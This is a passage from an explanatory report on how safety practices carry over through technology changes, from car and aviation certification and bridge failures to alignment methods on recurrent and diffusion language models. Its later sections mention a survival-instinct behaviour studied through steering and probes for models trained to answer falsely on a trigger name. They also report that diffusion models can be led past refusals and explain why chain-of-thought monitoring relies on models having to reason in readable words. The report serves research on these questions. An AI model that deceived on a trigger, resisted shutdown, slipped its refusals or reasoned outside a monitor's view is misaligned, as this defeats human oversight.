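These early assessments were based on the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 and assumed that a network is one component in an otherwise hand-programmed system. Salay and colleagues advised against letting a single network turn camera images directly into steering commands, because it has no separate parts with stable functions to check.

*Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites the current edition of ISO 26262, from 2018, and two newer documents. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has malfunctioned but the system isn't good enough, for instance because a sensor works poorly in fog. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, specifically covers AI. It is a "publicly available specification" (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full standard.

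ISO/PAS 8800 supplements the older standard, ISO 26262. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies both to a model that estimates the charge left in a car's battery. Developers first decide which parts of the system ISO 26262 still covers, then use ISO/PAS 8800 for the AI model and the AI system that contains it. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), developers should base the AI system's safety requirements partly on a definition of its possible inputs and on weaknesses that appear in use.

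*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) observes that attention has moved from the implementation to the data and tools. It adds that developers can use ISO/PAS 8800 only after someone has translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into an error rate for the AI component, and that nobody has yet done this for cars that drive themselves but can ask a person to take over.

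*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines the use of large language models in cars and finds further gaps in both ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448. For example, ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment.

### Two aviation rules that lose their meaning

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires developers to trace code to requirements. Suppose one requirement is that a warning must sound if the aircraft is below 500 feet with its wheels up. A reviewer should be able to find the lines that compare the altitude with 500 and check the wheels. The reviewer should also be able to pick any line and find the requirement it serves, because a line that serves none may do something nobody wanted.

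The code that runs a neural network mostly multiplies numbers by weights and adds up the results. A reviewer can trace every line to the requirement to run the network, but not to the requirement to recognise a runway, because the same code with different weights might recognise cats. The reviewer can't trace the weights either, because no one chose any of them to meet a particular requirement. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the joint committee writing a new aviation standard, identifies this as a gap in current certification. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Systems for Safety Critical Applications in Aerospace* (2024) adds that even linking the weights to the training data is difficult, because models are large and opaque and training involves randomness.

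DO-178C also requires developers to measure how much of the code's structure their tests exercise. The strictest measure, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, is modified condition/decision coverage. The tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program raises panels on the wings to slow the aircraft if it is on the ground and the pilot has applied either the brakes or reverse thrust. Four tests are enough:

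| Test | On the ground | Brakes | Reverse thrust | Panels rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the aircraft is on the ground, tests 1 and 3 only in the brakes, and tests 3 and 4 only in reverse thrust. If a programmer had added a fourth condition that was not in the requirements, tests based on those requirements would probably not exercise it fully, and measuring coverage would reveal the gap.

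In a typical network, a single image runs almost every line of code. A few images can therefore achieve full code coverage even if the network can't recognise a runway in the rain. Researchers have proposed substitutes, including neuron coverage, which counts how many of the network's internal units the tests activate. But a unit usually has no stated purpose, so activating it doesn't test any particular requirement.

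### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its replacement "learning assurance". Developers must show that they have found and corrected errors in the data and the training, and that the model will perform well enough on inputs it has not seen.

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and testing coming up the other. Learning assurance has a W-shaped process. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) explains that the first V covers the design and validation of the model, and the second covers its implementation and verification on the hardware that will run it. EASA (2024) reported on a research project that had turned the W into a practical sequence of steps. For a runway detector, the process might go like this:

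1. Engineers define the conditions in which the detector must work, such as the weather, light and types of runway.
2. They collect images that represent those conditions and set some aside for testing.
3. They train the network and record the data and settings they used.
4. They test the trained network on images it has not seen.
5. They convert it to run on the aircraft's computer and check that it still performs as required.

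DO-178C still applies when developers turn the trained model into aircraft software, according to *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024). An error in the conversion is an ordinary software error that the old methods can find.

For neural networks, coverage of operating conditions partly replaces coverage of code. Five kinds of weather, four levels of light and ten types of runway make 200 combinations, and even a million images could miss some of them. An engineer can find the missing combinations and collect more images. But people have to decide which conditions matter, whereas a tool can list every branch in a program. If nobody thinks of snow on the runway lights, the data can appear complete without it.

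This table compares the old requirements with their replacements for cars and aircraft:

| Old requirement | Assumption behind it | Does it hold for trained networks? | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specify a component's behaviour completely | Someone can state the right output for every input | Rarely, for tasks such as recognising pedestrians | A partial specification and requirements for the data |
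| Trace each line of code to a requirement | A person wrote each line for a reason | No, because the behaviour is in the weights | Records linking requirements, data, training and the finished model |
| Measure how much of the code the tests exercise | Different behaviour follows different paths through the code | Mostly not | Measuring how well the data cover the operating conditions |
| Review the program by reading it | A reviewer can follow its logic | Only for simple or transparent models | More interpretable models and tools that explain outputs |
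| Check outputs with an independent monitor | The monitor doesn't depend on how the component works | Yes | None needed |

### Rules still in draft at the end of 2026

The aviation committee combines a working group from SAE International, an engineering standards body, with one from EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation equipment. The two groups have been working since 2019 on a standard that SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. It is likely to become a recognised way to comply with EASA's rules.

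The committee's 2025 draft covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It also excludes the two most critical classes of system, in which a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. The worst failures possible in the systems it covers are "major" ones, which regulators generally want to happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. By the earlier calculation for failure-free tests, about 300,000 hours without a failure would support that rate, compared with 3 billion for the catastrophic class. DO-178C doesn't require the strictest coverage measure for software at this level anyway.

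Publication has slipped repeatedly. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) gave mid-2025 as the latest expected date for a first version. SAE's first ballot, which ended in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments, and that August the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. The working group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, and gives 7 December as the date of the next meeting. A second issue is supposed to cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards.

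EASA's rules are also unfinished. The agency published its first proposal on 10 November 2025, with general standards for AI that assists people or works with them. A second proposal, applying these standards to particular areas of aviation, was to follow in 2026 (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*). Comments on the first closed in March, but as of September EASA had published neither its responses nor the second proposal (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). In June, EASA (2026) released draft guidance that extends to reinforcement learning and to advanced automation, where a person may not be present.

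### Rules that apply and rules that work

Salay and colleagues' figure of 40 per cent is a share of methods and doesn't measure how many accidents those methods prevent. Most of the methods they ruled out are ways to write clearer code, and losing them may matter little. If Leveson is right that faulty requirements cause almost all software accidents, losing the complete specification is much more serious, even though it is only one item on the list.

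A rule can still apply after a technology changes without keeping anyone safe. Engineers could still apply MIL-HDBK-217 to newer electronic parts, and airlines could apply the 60-minute rule to jets, but only the 60-minute rule still did much for safety. A clause-by-clause review would have found that both applied, but only accident and failure records could have shown which one still helped. No such records exist yet for aircraft approved under EASA's AI rules or ED-324, because neither is final.

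## Theories of why safety knowledge survives or is lost

Within a few years of moving to transistors, engineers stopped relying on marginal checking to prevent failures, but military contractors kept using the failure-rate handbook for decades. A good theory would explain this difference and help people predict which practices will outlast their justification in the next paradigm change. Historians, engineers and management scholars have proposed several relevant theories, though most of them were trying to explain something else, such as why leading companies lose their markets or why bridges collapse.

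### Knowledge of parts and knowledge of how they fit together

Henderson and Clark's *Architectural Innovation* (1990) argues that a manufacturer needs both component knowledge, which is about the parts of a product, and architectural knowledge, which is about how the parts work together. ("Architecture" here means the arrangement of a product's parts, not the structure of an AI model.) Once an industry settles on a standard design, engineers keep studying the parts but stop asking how to fit them together. Their knowledge of the fit survives in routines, such as who meets whom, which reports people read closely and which fix they try first.

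Those routines can mislead when a new technology doesn't fit them. In the 1970s a carmaker used its usual methods to design a hood in a new high-strength steel, which allowed thinner and lighter panels. In tests, the hood vibrated along with the engine. The usual methods had always worked with ordinary steel, "although no one knew quite why". Ordinary steel had apparently protected against vibration without anyone saying so.

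Henderson and Clark's main evidence comes from aligners, machines that help to make computer chips by shining light through a patterned mask onto a coated silicon wafer. They collected costs and sales for every development project from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people. The basic optics hardly changed in that time, but manufacturers rearranged the machine four times. Each time, a newcomer took the lead:

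| Generation of aligner | Leading maker and its share of sales to 1986 | Share won by the previous generation's leader |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Cobilt, 44% | |
| Proximity | Canon, 67% | Cobilt, none listed |
| Scanning projection | Perkin-Elmer, 78% | Canon, 21% |
| First stepper | GCA, 55% | Perkin-Elmer, 10% |
| Second stepper | Nikon, 70% | GCA, 12% |

In a contact aligner the mask touches the wafer, which can damage the mask or contaminate the wafer. A proximity aligner leaves a small gap, so the mechanism that sets the gap must be very accurate. Kasper Instruments, which had about half the market for contact aligners in 1973, treated its proximity machine as a contact aligner with a small modification. When customers complained about accuracy, Kasper blamed errors in the customers' processing, because those had been the main problem with contact aligners. Its engineers then examined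 Canon's better machine and called it "merely a copy" of their own. AECL's engineers made a similar mistake with the Therac-25 when they suspected that a small switch had failed, a kind of fault they already understood.

The aligner history is detailed, but Henderson and Clark chose the industry partly because it offered several examples of the effect they were looking for. Kasper also had trouble with high-volume manufacturing and went through several changes of management. A company can lose its market just by learning more slowly than a rival, but it takes much more than that to cause an accident.

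A later field study, *Architectural knowledge generation* (2019), found that the two kinds of knowledge could not be perfectly separated. Companies can guard against the loss. *Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm* (Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt, 2001) used aircraft engine controls to show that firms know more than they need for what they make because the extra knowledge helps them cope when parts interact unpredictably. Prencipe (2000) found that engine makers also deepened their knowledge of parts they bought from suppliers, so that they could specify, test and integrate them.

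Henderson and Clark's theory suggests that in a paradigm switch, engineers will see that they must learn about the new part but will overlook its effects on everything around it. For example, they say, established aircraft makers knew they needed expertise in jet engines but did not foresee how the engines would interact with the rest of the plane.

According to AcaWiki's summary of *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*, Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson proposed a simpler division in 1986, between changes that enhance the competence organisations already have and changes that destroy it and let newcomers in. Data on airlines, cement makers and minicomputer makers supported their hypotheses, but the airlines had gone through no competence-destroying change, so the effects of such a change could not be tested in that industry.

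The division also depends on whose competence is being considered. Airline pilots found jets easier to handle in some respects, while naval pilots had to unlearn their way of landing on a carrier. *From Old Competence Destruction to New Competence Access*, a comparison of two changes in cancer drug research, adds that researchers have to ask whether an organisation can acquire the new skills. The Navy tried to teach its pilots those skills in training squadrons.

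### Success that outlasts understanding

The engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker argued in 1977 that a long run of success can itself erode safety knowledge. They examined 143 structural accidents and found a pattern in several famous bridge failures, which Brady, in *The 30 year failure cycle*, describes:

| Year | Bridge | Type | Cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1847 | Dee, Britain | Trussed iron girder | Beams buckled sideways |
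| 1879 | Tay, Britain | Truss | Wind load, among other factors |
| 1907 | Quebec, Canada | Cantilever | Compressed members buckled |
| 1940 | Tacoma Narrows, US | Suspension | Motion caused by wind |
| 1970 | Milford Haven, Britain, and West Gate, Australia | Steel box girder | Steel plates buckled |

In early bridges of each type, the factor that later caused collapses had little effect. Its effect grew as engineers built longer and lighter bridges, until it determined whether a bridge stood. By then, Sibly and Walker wrote, engineers had forgotten the basis of their design methods and the limits within which those methods were valid.

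The Tacoma Narrows Bridge is the clearest example of a safety practice being lost because it worked. In the 1850s John Roebling, who later designed the Brooklyn Bridge, knew that wind could wreck a suspension bridge, and used trusses and extra cables to keep the deck stable. This worked so well that later designers stopped worrying about wind and gradually left the stiffening out. The deck at Tacoma weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 on the George Washington Bridge, and was less than half as wide for its length. The bridge collapsed in a 42-mile-per-hour wind. Other suspension bridges had already moved in the wind, but the designer either did not know this or went ahead anyway.

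The failures came 32, 28, 33 and 30 years apart. Sibly and Walker suggested that 30 years may be long enough for a communication gap to open between generations of engineers, but they offered the timing as a point for discussion, not a serious finding. In 1993 the civil engineer Henry Petroski extended the pattern, speculating that another major bridge would fail around 2000, probably a cable-stayed one, in which straight cables run from the towers to the deck.

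No completed cable-stayed bridge had failed in this way by the time Petroski returned to the subject in American Scientist (2004). He instead counted two footbridges, the Passerelle Solferino in Paris and the Millennium Bridge in London, which did not fall but swayed so much under walking crowds in 1999 and 2000 that the authorities closed them. Petroski excludes the Minneapolis bridge that collapsed in 2007 because its steel connecting plates were too small, although Discover magazine suggested that its collapse had fulfilled the prediction seven years late.

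Five dates are too few to support a cycle, even though the gaps between them are strikingly regular. If failures happened at random with the same average spacing, all four gaps would fall between 28 and 33 years only about once in 75,000 tries. But that calculation is valid only if the list was drawn up by a fixed rule, and the rule here leaves a lot of room for judgement. The list omits the Silver Bridge between Ohio and West Virginia, which collapsed in 1967 and killed 46 people. According to the official finding quoted in US Deadly Events' *Silver Bridge Collapse*, the cause was a kind of cracking that engineers had not known to expect when they designed the bridge in 1927. And if a swaying footbridge counts as a failure, the cable-stayed bridges whose cables shook throughout the 1990s should count too, and then the gap is no longer 30 years.

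The mechanism is more convincing than the timing because it rests on each bridge's design history. It applies when engineers extend a design rather than replace it, so it suggests that a new paradigm should be fairly safe at first, while people are still cautious, and become dangerous after a long run of success.

### Reliability that comes from experience

Butler and Finelli showed that no feasible test can establish the reliability that airliners need. Yet regulators have mostly been right about how reliable new airliners would be. Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, explains this by arguing that regulators really infer a new airliner's reliability from that of earlier, very similar airliners, rather than from tests.

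Learning from flight experience makes aircraft safer under three conditions. First, designs have to change slowly, so that old experience stays relevant. Airlines did not get computerised flight controls or large composite structures until air forces had used them for decades. Second, many nearly identical aircraft have to fly for many hours, so that rare problems appear. Third, manufacturers have to investigate each failure and refine the design, a habit that the historian Edward Constant called "recursive practice".

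Concorde, the supersonic airliner, differed from standard airliners in its wings, engines, materials and cruising height. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights before one crashed in 2000. Downer concludes that Concorde was an order of magnitude less reliable than ordinary airliners. One crash is weak evidence for that, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the crash rate runs from about one in 2 million flights to one in 9,000. But so wide a range supports Downer's larger argument, since even 27 years of service could not show how safe the design was. Nuclear reactors have the same problem. Only about 400 were operating in 2011, and they differed from one another far more than airliners do.

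Critics question whether aviation is as conservative as Downer claims. Rebecca Slayton and Graham Spinardi found that many engineers saw the move to composite airframes as a radical innovation. Downer acknowledges their research but replies that it only shows how conservative the engineers are. He may be right, but without an independent measure of how radical a change is, the theory is hard to test, because one can always say that a new aircraft that turned out to be safe was not very new.

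The Breakthrough Institute's *Wide-Body Aircraft* describes commercial aviation as much more innovative than nuclear power and argues that reactors should become much smaller. Small reactors built in large numbers would also produce more of the service experience that Downer says the industry lacks.

Downer's theory predicts that engineers who switch to a radically different technology will lose their evidence of safety even if they keep all their skills. An airline might maintain a completely new kind of aircraft perfectly and still have no good estimate of how often it will crash.

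### Use that runs ahead of understanding

Leveson's *High-pressure steam engines and computer software* (1992; reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter*, 2021) compares software with steam engines. James Watt built engines that ran at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch and opposed higher pressures because boilers might explode. Soon after his patent expired in 1800, other engineers built high-pressure engines, which were more powerful and cheaper to run.

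Engineers came to understand the steam engine much faster than the boiler, which was the part that exploded. They fitted boilers with safety valves and lead plugs meant to melt if the boiler overheated. But they did not know how pressure built up inside or how corrosion weakened the metal, and operators had good economic reasons to override the devices. Explosions became more frequent. The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848.

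A British parliamentary committee recommended frequent boiler inspections in 1817, but nobody acted on the advice. In the United States, the Franklin Institute spent six years on experiments that disproved popular ideas about why boilers burst. Congress passed an effective law for steamboats in 1852, after further disasters, but the law did not cover locomotives or factory boilers. In 1905 boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain, which by then enforced high standards, and 383 in the United States. The US population was only about twice as large, which explains little of the difference, though the number of boilers may explain more.

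Leveson saw the same pattern in software. People were putting computers in charge of dangerous equipment before anyone understood why programmers make mistakes. They also borrowed safeguards without checking the assumptions behind them. For example, they had several programs vote on an answer because voting had worked for hardware. On this theory, people adopt a new technology widely, accidents follow, and only then do research and standards develop to prevent more.

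Leveson's own paper describes a partial exception, Britain's extensive regulation of high-voltage electricity in the technology's early years. Critics blamed the rules for making electrification slow and expensive, while British engineers believed that lighter regulation in the United States caused more accidents. Both may have been right. Either way, standards do not always have to wait for a long series of disasters, although early ones can be stricter than necessary because nobody yet knows which precautions matter.

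### Who brings about a switch

Constant's book *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980) is about the people who start a switch to a new technology. In Constant's account, technical knowledge belongs to communities of engineers who share a way of solving problems and pass it on. The designers of piston engines were still improving them in the 1930s and had no crisis of the kind Kuhn described in science. But aerodynamic theory implied that aircraft could fly much faster than propellers could efficiently drive them. Constant called this a "presumptive anomaly", which occurs when science indicates that the existing technology will fail, or that another will do much better, under conditions nobody has reached yet.

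The people who acted on it mostly came from outside the piston-engine community. Frank Whittle was a British air force officer, and Hans von Ohain was a German physicist. If this is typical, a switch could lose safety knowledge simply because the people who have it don't build the new technology. Outsiders might never learn a precaution that the older community followed out of habit, though they would also be less likely to keep a useless one.

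Hermione Giffard's *Making Jet Engines in World War II* (2016) gives less credit to individual inventors and more to the organisations that developed and produced the engines. If established companies do most of the work of making a new engine dependable, much of what they know about testing, materials and manufacture can carry over even when the original idea came from an outsider.

### Tubes, jets and digital control

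The move to transistors fits Henderson and Clark's theory in one respect. Engineers studied the new part closely, but the failure-rate handbook kept an old assumption about how parts combine. The handbook's formula for memory chips resembles the case of the bridges because engineers extended it too far, although it erred on the side of caution. Sony resembles Constant's outsiders and Tushman and Anderson's newcomers because it entered the American market with transistor radios while RCA, which had built a prototype, held back.

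None of these theories explains why engineers dropped marginal checking, which was also a routine, without much trouble. Who bears the burden of an outdated practice better explains why some practices persist and others don't. Transistors were far more reliable than tubes almost from the start, so the switch did not reduce safety, even though Downer is right that it made years of data on tubes irrelevant as evidence of safety.

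The Comet crashes came within two years of the jet entering service. This doesn't fit Sibly and Walker's theory, which places the danger late in a design's life, unless one counts the pressurised cabin as the established design and the Comet as the aircraft that stretched it too far. Henderson and Clark's theory fits better, because the new engine caused trouble in the fuselage by taking the aircraft to greater heights. But their theory also implies that the FAA would overlook what else the extra engines supplied when it relaxed the 60-minute rule, and the FAA recognised this before relaxing it.

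Digital control supports Henderson and Clark's theory better than the other cases do. It was obvious that a computer was not an analog circuit, but less obvious that four separate channels could now fail together. Leveson's sequence fits radiotherapy, where AECL added an independent shut-off circuit only after six overdoses. It fits reactors badly, because the US nuclear regulator demanded protection against shared software errors before any such error was known to have disabled a whole safety system. Decades of concern about common-cause failures in older equipment probably helped the regulator see the danger early. Constant's outsiders do not appear in this case, because AECL was an established manufacturer that adopted computers itself.

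Downer's theory fits the reactors well, since decades of digital operation have not yet shown how likely a common-cause failure is.

### The problem of selection bias

Anyone looking for lessons in the history of technology will find more disasters than smooth transitions, because disasters lead to inquiries, books and lawsuits. This can make a harmless practice look dangerous. Suppose engineers kept an outdated rule in 80 out of 100 changes of technology and dropped it in the other 20, and that eight of the 80 and two of the 20 ended in disaster. A historian who studied only the ten disasters would find the rule in eight of them and might well blame it, even though the disaster rate was 10 per cent with or without it.

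Most of the theories are vulnerable to this problem. Sibly and Walker started from accidents, Leveson chose a technology known for its explosions, and Henderson and Clark chose an industry in which leaders kept losing their position. Such cases can show that a mechanism exists but not how often it operates, because nobody counted the bridge designs that engineers extended successfully or the companies that rearranged the components of their products and kept their lead.

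Records of failure are also biased by uneven reporting. Engineers Ireland's *Why do bridges fail* discusses a database of American bridge failures in which New York has an unusually large number. The state ran the database, so it was probably just more diligent about reporting.

Some technologies change paradigm gradually, and these transitions attract less attention and leave historians no dramatic event to explain. Aircraft engine makers moved to digital control this way. Mukai (2014), in *Technological Change from Analog to Digital Aircraft Engine Control System*, points out that electronic controls were already gradually appearing in the period that other researchers had classified as hydromechanical. A gradual change gives engineers time to gain experience with one new element while they still rely mostly on the older system.

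An industry can appear to change technology smoothly because another group had the accidents first. Airlines took up jets after air forces and navies had flown them for years, with heavy losses. Downer describes military aviation as an unofficial test programme for civil aircraft. A study of airlines alone would overstate how easily an industry can change its technology, because it would leave out those military losses.

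One remedy is to choose the cases before looking at their outcomes. Tushman and Anderson came closest to this because they followed whole industries through several changes of technology, but they measured which companies entered and left rather than which safety practices survived. A comparable study of safety would list every major change of technology in a field over a fixed period. For each one, including those where nothing went wrong, it would record which practices engineers kept, changed or dropped, and count the accidents.

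Another remedy is to make forecasts that can be proved wrong. Petroski deserves credit for naming a type of bridge and an approximate date in advance, but his forecast would have been a better test if he had also defined what would count as a failure. The next failure in the supposed cycle is due around 2030, and Brady reports that Petroski still considered cable-stayed bridges the most likely to fail.

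## Experiments that move alignment methods between AI architectures

AI researchers can test directly whether a safety method still works on a different architecture, whereas historians can only reconstruct what happened to a safety practice when a technology changed. Models with other architectures already exist, and anyone can download some of them. Researchers have tested interpretability in this way more than preference training. Most of the evidence on chain-of-thought monitoring comes from the newest leading models, which can do more and more reasoning without writing it down.

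### Steering a recurrent model

State-space models are a kind of recurrent neural network (RNN). All RNNs carry forward a running summary of the text, called the state. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tested three interpretability methods on two recurrent designs, RWKV and the state-space model Mamba.

The researchers compared Mamba, with 2.8 billion weights, to BTLM, a transformer with about 3 billion. Both had been trained on the same text dataset, and the researchers then trained both on the same chat data. They also compared a 7-billion-weight RWKV with Meta's Llama 2 of the same size. That comparison is weaker, because Meta had trained Llama 2 for chat in its own way, so a difference could come from the training rather than the architecture.

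One of the methods was steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. It has four steps:

1. Researchers collect pairs of prompts that contain the same two-choice question, for example whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. One prompt ends with the answer that shows the behaviour they are studying, and the other with the opposite answer.
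2. They run the model on every prompt and record the activations of one layer at the answer letter.
3. They average the activations for each kind of answer and subtract one average from the other. The result is a steering vector.
4. While the model answers new questions, they add a multiple of that vector, usually between −3 and 3, to the same layer. Then they check how much the probability of the behaviour changes.

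The method assumes that the behaviour corresponds to roughly the same direction in the activations from one question to the next. It also assumes that each layer adds its result to a running total, which engineers call the residual stream:

h_next = h + F(h)

Here h is the running total and F is what the layer computes. A vector added at a middle layer therefore reaches all the later layers. In a transformer, F includes attention, the operation that relates a word to the words before it. Mamba and RWKV compute F differently but keep the running total, so Paulo and colleagues could use the method unchanged.

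They tested seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and a survival instinct. On Mamba, steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15, compared with 0.2 on BTLM. It had little or no effect on sycophancy and refusal in either model. At the larger size, steering had less effect on RWKV than on Llama 2 for some behaviours, again including sycophancy and refusal. However, its effects on RWKV were more consistent from layer to layer.

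These figures are for the best layer at each strength, which makes steering look more effective in every model. The researchers also did not rescale the vectors to a common length, so a multiplier of 3 may be a stronger push in one model than in another. The results support the claim that steering works on recurrent models, but they don't show exactly how much weaker it is there.

Recurrent models also have a state, which gave the researchers something new to steer. They applied the same subtraction to the state and found that adding the resulting vector changed behaviour too. Steering the activations and the state together worked slightly better than steering either alone, but the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects, perhaps because changing the activations already changes the state. In one demonstration, they made a vector from an instruction to use French and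 an instruction to write in English. They added it to RWKV's state just before the model began a story about dogs, and the model wrote the story in French. Ordinary steering adds its vector at every word, but one change was enough here because the model carried its state forward.

### Reading predictions and hidden answers

Paulo and colleagues also tested the tuned lens, which shows what word a model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. A small adapter, trained separately for each layer, converts that layer's activations into the form the final layer uses. Researchers score the prediction by its perplexity, which is roughly the number of words the prediction is spread across, so lower is better.

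Perplexity fell steadily from layer to layer in the recurrent models, as it does in transformers. But in Mamba's earliest layers, the lens mostly displayed the word the model had just read. This happened because Mamba uses the same table of numbers to read words in and write them out, not because it is recurrent. Since two models can differ in several ways at once, it is easy to attribute a result to the architecture when another difference caused it.

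The third test is the most relevant to alignment because it concerned models that give false answers despite having the information to correct them. The researchers trained models to answer truthfully when the name Alice appeared in a prompt and falsely when the name Bob did. They then built probes, which are simple formulas for predicting the true answer from a model's activations. They fitted the probes only on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard questions with Bob. They also built an anomaly detector intended to flag hard questions that came with Bob rather than Alice.

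The scores below give the chance that a probe or detector ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Way of fitting the probe | Probe, Mamba | Probe, transformer | Detector, Mamba | Detector, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Difference in means | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
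| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression on contrasting pairs | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

The probes worked slightly better on Mamba and the anomaly detectors slightly worse. (Paulo and colleagues' summary gives 0.52 for the transformer's last probe, but their results for the eleven tasks average 0.71.) The type of question mattered far more than the architecture. Mamba's difference-in-means probe scored 0.98 on judging sentiment but about 0.5 on squaring numbers and modular arithmetic, and the transformer's did almost as badly on those two. Both models were poor at these two tasks even when they were supposed to answer correctly, so their activations may have contained little knowledge for a probe to find.

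Paulo and colleagues concluded that the methods largely work on recurrent models without modification. That is a fair summary for the three methods they tested, which all use the residual stream. They did not test methods that trace a computation step by step through a model's components, and those methods depend much more on which components the model has.

### Sparse features and recurrent memory

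Later work has studied the state itself, which transformers don't have. A common tool for studying transformers is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero. It is trained to rebuild the original activations from as few of these numbers as possible. Researchers hope that each number will correspond to a single concept, so that they can see which concepts are active at each word.

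A recurrent state is harder to read in this way. In simplified form, the model updates it at each word by

s_new = a × s_old + (what the model takes from the new word)

If the decay factor a is always 0.9, a word's contribution shrinks to 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, after another twenty words. In Mamba, a depends on the current word, so one word's contribution may persist for pages while another's disappears at once. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026) contrasts this with a transformer, whose activations at each position break down into features of that word, such as its grammatical role. A concept active in a recurrent state could come from any earlier point in the text, so the features may show what the model has retained without showing where it came from.

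*WriteSAE* (2026) extends sparse autoencoders to recurrent states. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) identifies groups of activations that limit Mamba's performance. Steering those groups consistently improved the model, and the researchers extended the method to other state-space models. They also redesigned Mamba based on their findings. The redesigned versions performed best, but the team lacked the computing power to test each change separately. The researchers are unsure whether the approach would work on other architectures or on very large models. The work also aimed to improve performance rather than safety, so it only indirectly supports using interpretability to find or correct unwanted behaviour in state-space models.

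Hybrid models, which combine recurrent layers with attention, are the most important gap in these experiments. Paulo and colleagues left out one such model, StripedHyena 7B, because its attention layers put it outside their definition of a recurrent network. Recurrent layers have since reached large models such as Kimi K3, which has downloadable weights and uses a type called Gated DeltaNet. In a hybrid, an interpretability method might have to follow information from an attention layer into a recurrent state and back, and good results on purely recurrent or purely attention-based models don't guarantee that it can.

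### Preference training without word-by-word probabilities

Steering needs only activations, but the usual formulas for preference training need the probability that the model assigns to a whole answer. A model that writes word by word provides this directly, as the product of each word's probability given the words before it. If the three words of an answer have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the whole answer's probability is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18.

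One widely used method, direct preference optimization, starts with a pair of answers of which people prefer one. It compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the model from before training:

z = β × [log(p_new(preferred) / p_old(preferred)) − log(p_new(rejected) / p_old(rejected))]

loss = −log[1 / (1 + e^(−z))]

z is large when training has raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and β sets the scale. Training reduces the loss by increasing z. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually needs a similar ratio of new to old probabilities to keep each update from changing the model too much.

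These probabilities are harder to get from a diffusion language model, because it doesn't have to fill in the words from left to right. Even if it filled in only one word per pass, it could produce a ten-word answer in 3,628,800 different orders, and the exact probability would have to account for all of them.

Developers therefore put an estimate into the formula in place of the exact log-probability. They hide a random share t of the words in the finished answer, ask the model to predict them from the visible words, add up the log-probabilities it gives to the right words, and divide the sum by t. The estimate is the average of this result over many random choices of t and of the words to hide, and it is never higher than the true log-probability.

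Noise in the estimate slows training and also raises the average loss. Suppose the true value of z is 1, which gives a loss of 0.31. If the noisy estimate is equally likely to be 4 or −2, it still averages 1, but the average loss is 1.07. Training then adjusts the model as if it had learned the preference much less well than it has.

In 2025 the developers of LLaDA, a diffusion language model with 8 billion weights, reduced the noise in their estimates in two main ways. They averaged over more random choices, and they hid the same words from both the new model and the frozen copy. An unusually hard selection of words then lowered both estimates, so its effect largely cancelled out. After preference training, LLaDA scored 4.7 points higher on a school mathematics test and 4.0 points higher on an instruction-following test.

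Most of the method carried over. The preference data are the same, and so is any separate model that scores finished answers, because its only input is the text. The probability calculation depended on writing word by word, but developers could replace it with one that needs more computing and introduces some error.

Refusals may not carry over as well. In models that write word by word, safety training tends to act most strongly on the first few words of a reply, and a reply that begins as a refusal naturally continues as one. A diffusion model may determine later parts of its answer before the opening, so training that mainly affects the opening has less control over the rest. Safety researchers reported in 2025 that some diffusion models that refused direct harmful requests still complied when a request exploited the way they fill in text. A good refusal rate on tests written for transformers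 is therefore weak evidence about a diffusion model, unless the testers also look for weaknesses specific to it.

### How a model can reason without writing

Chain-of-thought monitoring depends on a limit in the ordinary transformer. The model makes one pass through its layers to produce each word, then adds that word to the input for the next pass. A long calculation takes many passes, so part of it has to go through words that a monitor can read. A word chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries less than 17 bits of information, while the activations behind it might consist of 8,192 numbers of 16 bits each, which is thousands of times as much.

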